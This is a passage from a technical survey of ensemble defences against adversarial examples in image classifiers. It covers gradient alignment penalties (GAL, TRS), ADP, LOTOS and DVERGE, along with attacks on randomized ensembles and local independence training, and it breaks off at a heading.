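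*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack when superposition formed, but was hesitant to extend this to real networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used superposition to explain why attacks transfer between networks. They trained pairs of small networks from different random starts. When the input features were independent, the networks arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. An independent replication in 2026 reproduced the main results for small networks, although some effects differed in size.

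Stevinson and colleagues also found signs of this interference in attacks on image classifiers, most clearly when they squeezed the layer before the output into a few dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In their view, the relabelled pictures are informative because the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of circuits that are useful on real pictures. Their evidence from a full-sized image network is indirect, because although adversarial training appeared to reduce superposition, they could not change superposition directly to see whether vulnerability changed too.

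For ensembles, the main difference is that Ilyas and colleagues look for brittle patterns in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features its direction overlaps with. If so, two heads could both recognise the animal in a picture and still disagree after an invisible change to it.

Superposition also complicates the use of weight decay, which favoured the visible concept in the worked example. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in a CIFAR-10 network, the number of dimensions it effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and attacks on it matched the pattern of interference much more closely. They suggest that strong weight decay may make a network more vulnerable.

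## Pushing input gradients apart: the gradient alignment penalty of 2019

Members of an ordinary ensemble share many weaknesses, so one perturbation can mislead most of them. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, tried to reduce this overlap during training so that an attack that fools one member would not fool the others.

The 2019 paper assumes an attacker who cannot see the ensemble's parameters but has its training data and knows the design of its networks. The attacker trains a surrogate model, makes adversarial examples for it, and relies on those examples also fooling the ensemble. Because an ensemble combines its members' predictions, the attack usually has to mislead several members at once. This gets harder as fewer perturbations work on more than one member.

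### From cosine similarity to a training loss

The existing ways of measuring this overlap were too slow to use at every training step, or involved functions that training cannot differentiate. Kariyappa and Qureshi used the members' loss gradients as a cheap substitute. Write g₁ for the gradient of member 1's loss with respect to the picture, g₂ for member 2's, and so on. The cosine similarity of two gradients is

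cos(gₐ, g_b) = (gₐ · g_b) / (‖gₐ‖ ‖g_b‖)

The cosine between the input gradients gₐ and g_b of members a and b is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A small step of length ε along gₐ changes member b's loss by about ε‖g_b‖cos(gₐ, g_b). At a cosine of 1, the best attack on member a is also the best attack on member b. At 0, the best attack on member a leaves member b's loss roughly unchanged, and below 0 it lowers that loss.

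For more than two members, they start from coherence, the largest cosine over all pairs. A maximum depends on only one pair at a time, which makes it slow to minimise, so they replace it with a smooth approximation called LogSumExp. The result is the Gradient Alignment Loss, or GAL:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)), summed over all pairs a < b

The full training loss for an ensemble of N members is

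(1/N) Σ J(θᵢ, x, y) + λ · GAL

The first term is the members' average loss on the labels. The second is the penalty, and its weight λ was 0.5 in the experiments.

An ensemble of five members has ten pairs. If all the gradients are at right angles to each other, GAL is log 10, or about 2.30, and if they all coincide, it is about 3.30. If one pair coincides and the other nine are at right angles, coherence is 1 but GAL is only about 2.46. GAL therefore behaves more like an average over the pairs than like the maximum it approximates.

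The penalty's lowest value for five members is 2.05, reached when the cosine between every pair of gradients is −1/4, because five directions cannot all be further apart than that. For N members the limit is −1/(N−1), which is only −0.02 for fifty. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that minimizing the penalty in a large ensemble therefore pushes gradients little further than right angles, which they expect independently trained models to have already. With five members, however, Kariyappa and Qureshi measured lower coherence after training with the penalty than without it.

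The penalty also required changing the networks' activation function. Many networks use ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is zero for negative inputs, and Kariyappa and Qureshi found that this put many zeros into the loss gradients. The cosine multiplies the gradients entry by entry, so each zero removes a term and the training signal that would pass through it. They switched to Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

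They also added noisy copies of the training pictures, to push the gradients apart around each picture as well as exactly at it.

### Results against transferred attacks

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for target ensembles of five small convolutional networks, each called Conv-4. The surrogate was another ensemble of five with the same design and training data, and the attacks raised the average loss of its members. A bound of 0.03 allows each pixel value to change by about 8 steps on the 255-step scale, and 0.09 allows about 23. PGD-CW makes many small changes that increase the loss and returns to the allowed range after each one. The last two columns give the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks.

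| Training | Unperturbed | PGD-CW, ε = 0.03 | PGD-CW, ε = 0.09 | Worst of five, ε = 0.03 | Worst of five, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% | 8.8% | 5.9% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| GAL | 82.4% | 43.9% | 11.6% | 35.0% | 5.6% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 82.9% | 62.1% | 42.8% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 80.5% | 66.9% | 54.3% | 66.9% | 54.2% |

GAL raised accuracy under PGD-CW from 8.8% to 43.9% at the smaller bound, but only from 5.9% to 11.6% at the larger one. Accuracy on unperturbed inputs fell by 2.7 points, and by 4.9 points for a deeper network, ResNet-20.

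Ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made for a separate, already trained network, helped more than GAL, with about the same downside. Combining the two helped further, most at a perturbation size of 0.09. Some of GAL's own gain may come from the noisy training images, because Kariyappa and Qureshi mention them only for the ensembles trained with GAL.

These tests are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can see the ensemble's parameters. *TRS* (2021), which proposes a later defence, reports such "white-box" attacks on ensembles trained with GAL. The ensembles classified 8.3% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, a third of the smaller bound above, and 0.6% when the limit was 0.02.

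### ADP, a penalty on the members' outputs

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a penalty that doesn't use gradients. Its adaptive diversity promoting regulariser, or ADP, lets all members give the correct label but makes them differ about the wrong ones. For a picture of a dog, one network might divide its remaining probability among car, frog and ship, while another divides it among plane, truck and cat.

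ADP removes the correct label from each member's list of probabilities and scales the remaining values to form a vector of length 1. It then rewards the volume these vectors span, which is largest when they are at right angles. A second term rewards uncertainty in the ensemble's average prediction, because without it the members could become fully confident in the correct label and leave no probability to divide among the incorrect labels.

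The large gains in robustness that Pang and colleagues reported disappeared under stronger attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) noticed that the original attacks had taken only ten steps and had probably stopped too early. Taking more and larger steps removed most of the reported robustness. Repeating the attack and adding a different kind of attack removed the rest.

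ADP did no better against attackers who could not see its parameters. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) simulated an attacker who queries the ensemble for image labels and trains a surrogate model on them. ADP did slightly worse than an undefended network on CIFAR-10 and about the same on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Mahmood and colleagues had no explanation for the CIFAR-10 result.

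ADP would not help separate the animal from the background in the cow and camel problem. With two labels, there is only one wrong label, so every member's scaled list is the single number 1 and ADP has nothing to diversify. With more labels, the members' second choices can differ from picture to picture, so they need not correspond to any consistent feature.

### Why the models must also be smooth

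GAL compares gradients at individual points, but an attack moves the image away from those points. *TRS* shows that two models' decision boundaries can lie arbitrarily close together and still be at right angles almost everywhere. For example, the boundaries could be two saw-toothed lines that follow the same path with their teeth out of step, so that one rises at 45° wherever the other falls at 45°. The models disagree only in the slivers between the lines, and smaller teeth make the slivers thinner without changing the angles.

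A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β times the distance the input moves. A perturbation of length ε at right angles to the gradient can still raise such a model's loss by up to ½βε². With ε = 0.5, this limit is 0.125 for β = 1 and 1 for β = 8. In a task with two labels, a model gives the wrong answer once its loss passes about 0.69, so an attack could transfer when β = 8 even if the models' gradients were perpendicular.

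*TRS* turns this into a bound on the probability that an attack aimed at a particular wrong label fools both models:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary pictures, and ℓ is the smallest loss either model has on any picture for the attacker's chosen label. B is the greatest length of their gradients and S is the largest cosine between them. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

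When ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.1, ℓ = 4, ε = 0.5, B = 2 and β = 1, making parallel gradients perpendicular lowers the bound from 5.7% to 4.9%. If only β is raised to 8, the bound for perpendicular gradients is 34%. The theorem uses the largest cosine over all possible inputs, but training can control the cosine only on and near the training pictures.

The TRS defence adds a smoothness penalty to the cosine penalty. It searches the neighbourhood of each training picture for the point where the gradients are longest, then shortens them there. It also uses the absolute value of the cosine, so the cosine penalty is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. GAL's penalty for two models is lowest when their gradients point in opposite directions, which would make any small change to the picture that helps one model hurt the other.

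The table shows white-box accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first attack is the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and PGD takes 50 steps.

| Penalty | Single step, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Absolute cosine only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine, plus gradient length at training pictures | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
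| Cosine, plus gradient length nearby (TRS) | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

With the cosine penalty alone, accuracy was 56.1% under a single-step attack but zero under PGD with half the perturbation size. PGD recalculates the gradient after each step, so this gap is consistent with gradients that change direction within a very short distance. Penalising gradient length only at the training images helped a little, while penalising it in their neighbourhood helped much more. Even so, TRS kept only 15.1% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.02.

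### Smoother members can share more attacks

*LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) made the networks in an ensemble smoother by limiting how much each layer could stretch its input, which limits how fast a network's output can change. Tighter limits made each member harder to fool, but an example that fooled one member was more likely to fool the others.

They support this with a bound. If neither model's loss can change faster than L per unit of distance, an attack of length ε can widen the gap between their average losses by at most 2Lε. A smaller L therefore makes the models behave more alike under attack. The bound also holds when an attack fools neither model, so the evidence for increased transfer comes mainly from the experiments.

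*TRS* and *LOTOS* conflict partly because they define smoothness differently. *TRS* defines it by how slowly the loss gradient changes, and *LOTOS* by how slowly the output changes. A function with a steep but constant slope is therefore smooth under the *TRS* definition but not under the *LOTOS* one. In practice, the TRS defence also shrinks gradients, which makes the output change more slowly, so the effect found in *LOTOS* could still reduce the defence's benefit.

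The method, also named LOTOS, combines the limit on stretching with a new diversity penalty. It finds the input directions that each layer amplifies most and penalises the corresponding layers of the other members for responding strongly to them. Applying the penalty to the first layer alone worked nearly as well as applying it to all the convolutional layers.

The table gives results for three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with attacks transferred from separately trained surrogates.

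| Training | Unperturbed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 30.3% |
| Limit on stretching only | 94.7% | 35.2% |
| LOTOS | 94.6% | 36.3% |
| TRS | 94.4% | 30.8% |
| TRS and limit on stretching | 94.1% | 35.9% |
| TRS and LOTOS | 92.7% | 41.5% |

Most of LOTOS's gain over ordinary training came from the limit on stretching, and the diversity penalty added only about one point. The penalty added more than five points when combined with TRS. TRS alone barely improved on ordinary training, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used its default settings without tuning it for this test.

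The diversity penalty mattered more in larger ensembles. In a separate test, going from three members to nine raised accuracy under attack from 32.2% to 45.1% with LOTOS, but only from 16.4% to 17.0% for ordinary ensembles, whose added members shared the same weaknesses.

More recently, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* repeats the finding that smoother models share more attacks, and treats it as an advantage. Its method for making a network forget some of its training images works better when adversarial examples also fool a network retrained without those images.

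### Different gradients without different concepts

Ensemble members with different weaknesses are enough for a defence, but an ambiguity detector needs members that use different concepts, and gradient alignment doesn't measure whether they do. In the worked example, where c was the background and u a faint camera trace, the heads 2c + 2u and 2c − 2u had perpendicular gradients but gave the same answer on every picture.

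The score can also be high when the concepts differ. Suppose s is the animal and the heads are 2s + 10u and 2c + 10u. The trace u is ±0.1 in the target pictures, so it shifts each output by 1, which is too little to change an answer. The first head therefore answers by the animal and the second by the background, and they disagree on exactly the pictures where those concepts give different labels, as an ambiguity detector requires. But the cosine between their gradients is 100/104, or about 0.96, because both heads respond strongly to the same invisible trace. GAL would penalise this useful pair heavily while accepting the useless one.

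The formula treats every direction in input space alike, whether or not a person could see a change along it. It is also local, and the gradient at one picture is little help in predicting how a deep network will respond to a change as large as turning a cow into a camel. GAL uses only the labelled training pictures, so it has no information about target pictures in which the animal appears without its usual background.

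If one head used the animal and the other used the background, their gradients would also be perpendicular, so the penalty allows the right solution but doesn't favour it.

A low score does not guarantee robustness. Adam and Speciel measure the share of small perturbations that lower every member's confidence in the correct label, assuming the models are roughly linear. The share is 1/2 for three identical models and 1/8 for three with perpendicular gradients. But three copies of one adversarially trained model could be harder to fool than three different ordinary models. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits and clothing, ensembles with a lower share tended to resist attacks better, although the strongest attack usually succeeded when larger perturbations were allowed, whatever the share.

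Kariyappa and Qureshi suggested, but did not test, using GAL to detect unusual inputs. They would apply the penalty, without the loss on the labels, to images outside the training distribution so that the ensemble's members disagree about them. Even if this worked, it would detect novelty rather than ambiguity, because it would flag an aeroplane as readily as a cow in the desert.

The smoothness penalty in TRS may be more useful for finding concepts than the cosine penalty. In the worked example, the head 2c + 40u has a gradient of length 40, compared with 2 for a head that uses the animal. Penalising gradient length would discourage the first head even though u never varies in the source data. The effect is weaker if the trace is spread over 10,000 pixels with a signal of 0.01 in each, because the weights on the trace then need a norm of only 4, which gives the head's gradient a length of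 √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5.

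## Giving each model different weaknesses: DVERGE

The gradient alignment penalty acts on the members' weaknesses only indirectly, through their gradients. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) targeted the weaknesses more directly by making pictures that exploit one member's weaknesses and training the other members to classify those pictures correctly. Each member keeps some weaknesses of its own. Yang and colleagues accepted this because adversarial training greatly reduces accuracy on unperturbed pictures.

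### Distilling a member's weaknesses

DVERGE adapts the matching procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their non-robust dataset, and limits how far each pixel can move. It takes two training pictures at random, such as a starting picture xₛ of a dog and a reference picture x of a frog. Gradient descent then alters the dog until one layer of member i responds to it almost as it responds to the frog:

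x′ᵢ = argmin ‖hᵢ(z) − hᵢ(x)‖², over all z with ‖z − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here hᵢ(z) is the list of values that the chosen layer computes for a picture z, just before its activation function. The resulting distilled picture, x′ᵢ, still looks like the dog, but member i should classify it as a frog, because that member's later layers receive nearly the same values as they would from the frog picture.

Yang and colleagues call this feature distillation. They took ten steps of gradient descent per picture and limited the change to each pixel to ε = 0.07 for ensembles of three models and 0.05 for ensembles of five or eight. The 0.07 limit is about 18/255, more than twice the usual bound for attacks on CIFAR-10, so some of these changes may be visible.

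### From a diversity measure to a training loss

If two members share weaknesses, a dog that the first classifies as a frog will also look like a frog to the second, whose loss for the label "frog" will be low. If their weaknesses differ, the second member still answers "dog" and its loss for "frog" is high. Yang and colleagues define the vulnerability diversity of two members as the average of this loss in both directions:

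d(fᵢ, fⱼ) = ½ E[Jᵢ(x′ⱼ, y) + Jⱼ(x′ᵢ, y)]

Jᵢ is member i's loss, y is the label of the reference picture (here "frog"), and E averages over pairs of pictures and over layers.

One could train each member to keep its ordinary loss low and d high. However, d has no upper limit, because the loss for a label is −log p, where p is the probability the member gives that label. This loss is 4.6 when p is 1% and 13.8 when p is one in a million. Training could keep raising d by pushing the probability of "frog" towards zero, even while the member got worse at ordinary pictures. Yang and colleagues warn that training might diverge. Raising d also doesn't favour the correct answer, because "aeroplane" raises it as much as "dog" does.

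They therefore replaced the reference label with the starting picture's label, yₛ, and minimised the loss instead of maximising it. This loss cannot fall below zero, and it gets there only if the member confidently answers "dog" for the altered dog. They also dropped the ordinary loss, since the distilled pictures are close enough to real ones that learning to classify them teaches the member to classify real ones too. Member i's final objective is to minimise

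E[Σ Jᵢ(x′ⱼ, yₛ)], summed over all other members j

### One training step

DVERGE starts with members already trained on ordinary images, so that they have useful features to distil. Starting from random weights gave slightly worse results, though still better than ADP or GAL. The algorithm picks a random layer at the start of each pass through the data, which keeps the members from adapting to the features of one layer.

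With two members and the same dog and frog, distillation produces two altered pictures of the dog. Member 1 classifies the first as a frog, and member 2 does the same with the second. Member 2 then takes a small training step towards answering "dog" for the first picture, and member 1 takes one for the second. Neither trains on the picture that exploits its own weakness. If member 2 relied on the same faint frog pattern as member 1, its training step reduces that reliance.

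The updated members distil the pictures in each new batch, so each member learns to avoid the others' current weaknesses. In a larger ensemble, every member trains on the pictures distilled by all the others.

Training three small networks this way took 10.5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1 hour for ordinary training, 7.5 for GAL and 11.5 for adversarial training.

### The objective accepts invisible differences

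Yang and colleagues say that a member can minimise this objective by using a different set of features from the other members, including non-robust features. Adversarial training discourages non-robust features, but under DVERGE they stay useful as long as the other members don't use them.

In the worked example, suppose the animal s and the background c both equal the label in the source data, and two faint patterns, v₁ and v₂, equal 0.1 times the label. With ε = 0.2, distillation can change a faint pattern from +0.1 to −0.1, but it can only lower s or c from 1 to 0.8. It doesn't change any coordinate that the member ignores. The table gives each head's loss on a picture distilled from the other head.

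| First head | Second head | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20v₁ | 20v₁ | 2.13 |
| 20v₁ | 20v₂ | 0.13 |
| 2c | 2c | 0.18 |
| 2s (animal) | 2c | 0.13 |

The objective penalises two heads for sharing a faint pattern, but two heads that use different faint patterns score exactly as well as a pair where one uses the animal and the other uses the background. Two identical heads that use the background score nearly as well, because a small perturbation cannot alter the background enough to change either head's prediction.

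For a defence, heads that use separate faint patterns are an intended solution. Each pattern helps predict the label on unperturbed pictures, so using them preserves accuracy. An attack on v₁ also doesn't affect the second head. Yang and colleagues expect DVERGE to be more accurate than adversarial training because it can use non-robust features, which are more common than robust ones.

Giving each model different weaknesses fails when the goal is to find different concepts. The many non-robust features that help the defence also give the heads more ways to differ without learning a second concept.

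DVERGE also doesn't reward its members for disagreeing about natural pictures, such as one of a cow in the desert. They all train towards the same labels, and Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, count it as a strength that several members learn to classify each example.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues tested ensembles of three, five and eight small ResNet-20 networks, averaging the members' probabilities to get the ensemble's answer. To measure how often attacks transfer between members, they took 1,000 test pictures that every member classified correctly and attacked one member at a time, changing each pixel by up to 0.03. In an ensemble of three DVERGE members, only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another. The rate was 60–70% with ADP, and more than 80% between two of the three members with GAL.

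For the black-box test, they attacked separately trained ordinary ensembles to make 30 perturbed versions of each picture. A picture counted as correct only if the defended ensemble classified all 30 versions correctly. For the white-box test, they attacked the defended ensemble directly. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with three members, then with eight.

| Training | Unperturbed | Black-box, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
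|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9%, 94.4% | 0%, 0% | 1.1%, 2.8% | 0%, 0% |
| ADP | 92.8%, 93.4% | 0%, 0% | 9.3%, 12.7% | 0%, 2.5% |
| GAL | 88.3%, 92.4% | 39.8%, 21.7% | 9.3%, 38.8% | 0%, 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.3%, 91.1% | 51.0%, 65.0% | 37.4%, 56.5% | 2.2%, 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2%, 79.4% | 73.2%, 74.9% | 69.1%, 70.9% | 48.2%, 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4%, 85.0% | 75.3%, 76.8% | 71.4%, 72.3% | 44.1%, 40.8% |

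DVERGE lost about three points of accuracy on unperturbed images, while adversarial training lost about 15. But DVERGE gave far less protection against white-box attacks, especially at the larger bound. Running the attacks for more steps lowered DVERGE's accuracy by at most about one point, so the attacks had run long enough, unlike those in the original tests of ADP.

Adding members made DVERGE more robust to both black-box and white-box attacks. Larger GAL ensembles did better against white-box attacks but worse against black-box ones.

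DVERGE does less well in the black-box test if the attacker knows the defence. When Yang and colleagues used other DVERGE-trained ensembles to generate the attacks, accuracy at ε = 0.03 fell to 23.8% for ensembles of three members and 32.0% for ensembles of eight. Separately trained DVERGE ensembles therefore still share many weaknesses, although the members of each ensemble share few.

Distilled pictures exposed shared weaknesses much more clearly when distillation was allowed to make larger changes. For two ordinary networks, raising the limit, ε, from 0.03 to 0.07 increased one network's average loss on the other's distilled pictures from 1.73 to 4.74. The larger loss corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 0.9%.

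| ε in training, three members | Transfer between members | Unperturbed | Black-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8–10% | 92.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.07 | 3–6% | 91.4% | 53.2% |

With the smaller ε, about nine in ten attacks made on one member already failed against another, yet the ensemble withstood almost none of the attacks made on outside models. The black-box test is stricter, since one successful attack out of 30 counts as a failure. Still, low transfer between members is weak evidence that they will resist attacks made on other models.

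Larger changes did not always give the members different weaknesses. In an ensemble of five trained with ε = 0.07, 79% of attacks on one member also fooled a second member, and 48% transferred in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues did not explain this.

### Does the method also teach robust features?

A member that learns from another member's distilled pictures to call every altered dog a dog might also come to rely on the visible dog, as it would under adversarial training. *TRS* describes DVERGE as essentially adversarial training across members, and suggests that this protects each member mainly along the direction of its gradient.

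The tests in *TRS* fit that suggestion. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, DVERGE kept 63.8% accuracy under the single-step attack, about 20 points more than the TRS defence. Under PGD it kept only 10.5%, about 5 points less than TRS. The gap under PGD was much larger on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where DVERGE kept 28.8% accuracy and TRS kept 85.1% with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel.

Yang and colleagues found some evidence of robust learning when they distilled from a fixed layer throughout training. The networks have three main blocks of layers, and the table shows results for three members.

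| Layer used for distillation | Black-box, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| End of first block | 50.7% | 39.3% |
| End of second block | 50.2% | 36.5% |
| End of third block | 32.8% | 31.0% |
| Output layer | 37.3% | 33.5% |
| Random layer | 51.0% | 37.4% |

Distilling from the deeper layers reduced the transfer of attacks between members, but it also lowered accuracy under both kinds of attack. Distilling from the first two blocks made each member noticeably harder to fool on its own at ε = 0.01, which Yang and colleagues call surprising. Part of DVERGE's protection therefore comes from more robust members rather than from differences between them.

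At the standard bound of 8/255, individual members lose most of their robustness. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) tested three DVERGE members that Yang and colleagues had released. Each member classified about 87% of pictures correctly when the perturbations targeted another member, but none when they targeted the member itself. If the members had mainly learned robust features, they should have resisted attacks aimed at them too.

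Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested a simpler scheme, boosted adversarial training, which Pinot and colleagues proposed in 2020. Its first network goes through adversarial training, and its second trains only on adversarial examples made for the first. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the first network kept 45.7% accuracy under attack and the second 0%. The second also scored 0% on street-number images, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even though it resisted attacks made for the first network well. This is strong evidence that learning to withstand attacks made for another model does not require robust features, but it is less direct evidence about DVERGE, where all the members keep changing and train on each other's images.

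The experiments that combine DVERGE with adversarial training support the same conclusion. Adding members gives the DVERGE term more weight relative to the adversarial term. Going from three members to eight raised accuracy on unperturbed pictures from 81.4% to 85.0% but lowered white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 from 44.1% to 40.8%. Halving the DVERGE term's weight in the eight-member ensemble lowered accuracy on unperturbed pictures and raised it under large perturbations. Yang and colleagues attribute this to fixed learning capacity, since learning more robust features leaves less room for diverse non-robust ones.

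A similar conflict appears in a different kind of defence. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that adding their diversity penalty to the limit on stretching reduced transfer between members, but left each member somewhat easier to fool than it was with the limit alone.

These results suggest that DVERGE makes members somewhat more robust to very small perturbations, but at the usual bound it mainly gives them different weaknesses. They don't show what those weaknesses are. Each member might rely on its own useful non-robust features, like v₁ and v₂ in the table, or the members might share most of their useful features and differ in private flaws, like the ones Nakkiran exploited. The relabelling experiment could help distinguish these cases. One could perturb pictures to fool one DVERGE member, label them with that member's wrong answers, and train a new network on them. If the new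 network did well on ordinary test pictures, the perturbations would have to contain useful features.

### Attacks on several members at once

Different weaknesses give less protection when an attacker can combine them. A max-norm bound limits the change to each pixel separately, so a single perturbation can reverse v₁ in some pixels and v₂ in others. In the worked example, this fools both heads without changing any pixel more than fooling one head would require.

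Dbouk and Shanbhag studied this for randomised ensembles, which pick one member at random to classify each picture. They proved that for linear models the usual attack, which raises the members' average loss, can fail even when a successful perturbation exists. Suppose a perturbation's total length is limited to ε, and each of two members is fooled by a change of 0.9ε, in directions at right angles to each other. A perturbation of length ε aimed halfway between them moves only about 0.71ε in each direction and fools neither. The same length aimed at one member would fool it and halve the ensemble's accuracy.

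They designed an attack that targets the members in turn and keeps a change only if it does not raise the ensemble's accuracy. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, it reduced the accuracy of the three-member DVERGE ensemble to 14.9%, compared with 43.4% for the usual attack. If it had fooled only one member per picture and the other two had still answered correctly 87% of the time, the ensemble's accuracy would have been about 58%. The attack must therefore often have found a perturbation that fooled several members, despite the low transfer between them.

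These figures apply to ensembles that choose a member at random, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged the members' answers. But Yu, Gao and Xu found in *MORA* that tests using leading attacks substantially overestimate the robustness of ensemble defences in general.

Deng and Mu tried to fix the members' shared weaknesses by training the ensemble further on images made to attack it as a whole. They usually gave each image to a member that already handled it relatively well, and they added a penalty for confident wrong answers. Under PGD attacks at 8/255, this raised DVERGE's accuracy from 41.4% to 42.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.0% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100.

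Their starting figures for CIFAR-10 probably describe DVERGE combined with adversarial training. The figures are 85.1% accuracy on unperturbed images and 41.4% under attack, close to the 85.0% and 40.8% that Yang and colleagues obtained for an eight-member ensemble trained with the combination. DVERGE alone had 91.1% and 10.7%. Anyone who takes 85.1% and 41.4% as results for DVERGE alone would greatly overestimate how well diversity protects an ensemble without adversarial training.

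Later defences have kept the idea of training members on each other's weaknesses. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes LAFED, which uses information about the other members' vulnerabilities to make the members' internal representations less alike. *Two is Better than One* (2025) builds compact ensembles using any of four diversity methods, including DVERGE, ADP and GAL. With ResNet-18 networks, the DVERGE version was the most accurate on most measures, but the four versions differed by at most two percentage points on any measure.

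## Models that each read a few pixels: the collage experiment

GAL pushes models' input gradients apart to make an ensemble resist attacks. Ross and colleagues push them apart to get models that fit the same data but generalise from it differently. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues used pictures containing four known concepts to test whether such a penalty makes models rely on different concepts. When they trained a handful of models with no further constraint, the models relied on different pixels instead.

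### Why perpendicular gradients mean independent outputs

Ross and colleagues call two models locally independent at an input if the small change that raises one model's output fastest does not change the other's output. They show that this is the same as statistical independence under a little random noise.

Take a picture x and add noise δ, which shifts every pixel value by an independent Gaussian amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is small, each model is nearly linear around x, so the changes in the two outputs are

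Δf₁ ≈ ∇f₁(x) · δ and Δf₂ ≈ ∇f₂(x) · δ

Both are weighted sums of the same Gaussian variables, so together they follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Their variances are σ²‖∇f₁‖² and σ²‖∇f₂‖², and their covariance is σ²(∇f₁ · ∇f₂). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels σ² and gives the correlation:

ρ = (∇f₁ · ∇f₂) / (‖∇f₁‖ ‖∇f₂‖) = cos(∇f₁, ∇f₂)

Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have a mutual information of −½ ln(1 − ρ²). Therefore

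I(Δf₁; Δf₂) = −½ ln(1 − cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂))

This is 0 when the gradients are perpendicular, 0.14 at a cosine of 0.5 and 0.83 at 0.9, and it grows without limit as the cosine approaches 1 or −1. Opposite gradients count as fully dependent, because one output then determines the other. Ross and colleagues therefore penalise the squared cosine, whereas GAL rewards gradients that point in opposite directions.

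Lee and colleagues use mutual information to compare predictions across many target pictures, whereas this formula describes what happens when noise disturbs a single picture.

For every pair of models, local independence training adds the squared cosine, averaged over the training data, to the ordinary loss as a penalty. Ross and colleagues tested it on tables of measurements. In one test they trained on the half of each dataset closest to the average and tested on the rest. The penalty clearly helped on two of five datasets. For radar returns from the ionosphere, the ensemble scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.87 for networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

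Ross and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care. With only 1,000 patient records for training, the penalty raised the score from 0.684 to 0.711, but with more than a million records it made no difference. Clinicians found one result from the smaller models useful. Ordinary networks had weakly linked high creatinine in the blood with survival, which confused the clinicians because high creatinine indicates kidney failure. When Ross and colleagues trained two networks with the penalty, one linked high creatinine with death, as the clinicians expected. The ordinary networks had apparently been relying on other signs of kidney failure that usually accompany high creatinine.

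Here the penalty did lead to a second interpretation of the data that a person could recognise. Each input was a meaningful quantity, such as age or urine output, so models with perpendicular gradients had to weigh them differently. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, and Ross and colleagues name images as a case where their assumptions fail.

### Independence in directions that natural pictures do not take

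Ross and colleagues warn in an appendix that decision boundaries can be perpendicular and still be equivalent in every dimension that matters. Teney and colleagues' central objection is that models can meet the perpendicularity condition in off-manifold directions, along which natural images do not vary, and still agree on every natural image.

Some algebra shows how little this costs. Suppose M models share the same gradient a along the manifold, so that their outputs respond identically to every natural change. Each model i also has an off-manifold part bᵢ. The dot product of two models' gradients is

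‖a‖² + bᵢ · bⱼ

This is zero for every pair if bᵢ · bⱼ = −‖a‖². That is possible for M models in M − 1 off-manifold dimensions if each bᵢ is √(M − 1) times as long as a. For two models, the invisible part bᵢ only has to be as long as the visible part a, as with the heads 2c + 2u and 2c − 2u in the worked example. For eight models, it has to be about 2.6 times as long.

Each collage has 256 pixel values, but Teney and colleagues estimate that the collages vary in about 24 dimensions. If that estimate is right, more than 200 models could have perpendicular gradients and still respond identically to natural changes.

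### Four concepts in one picture

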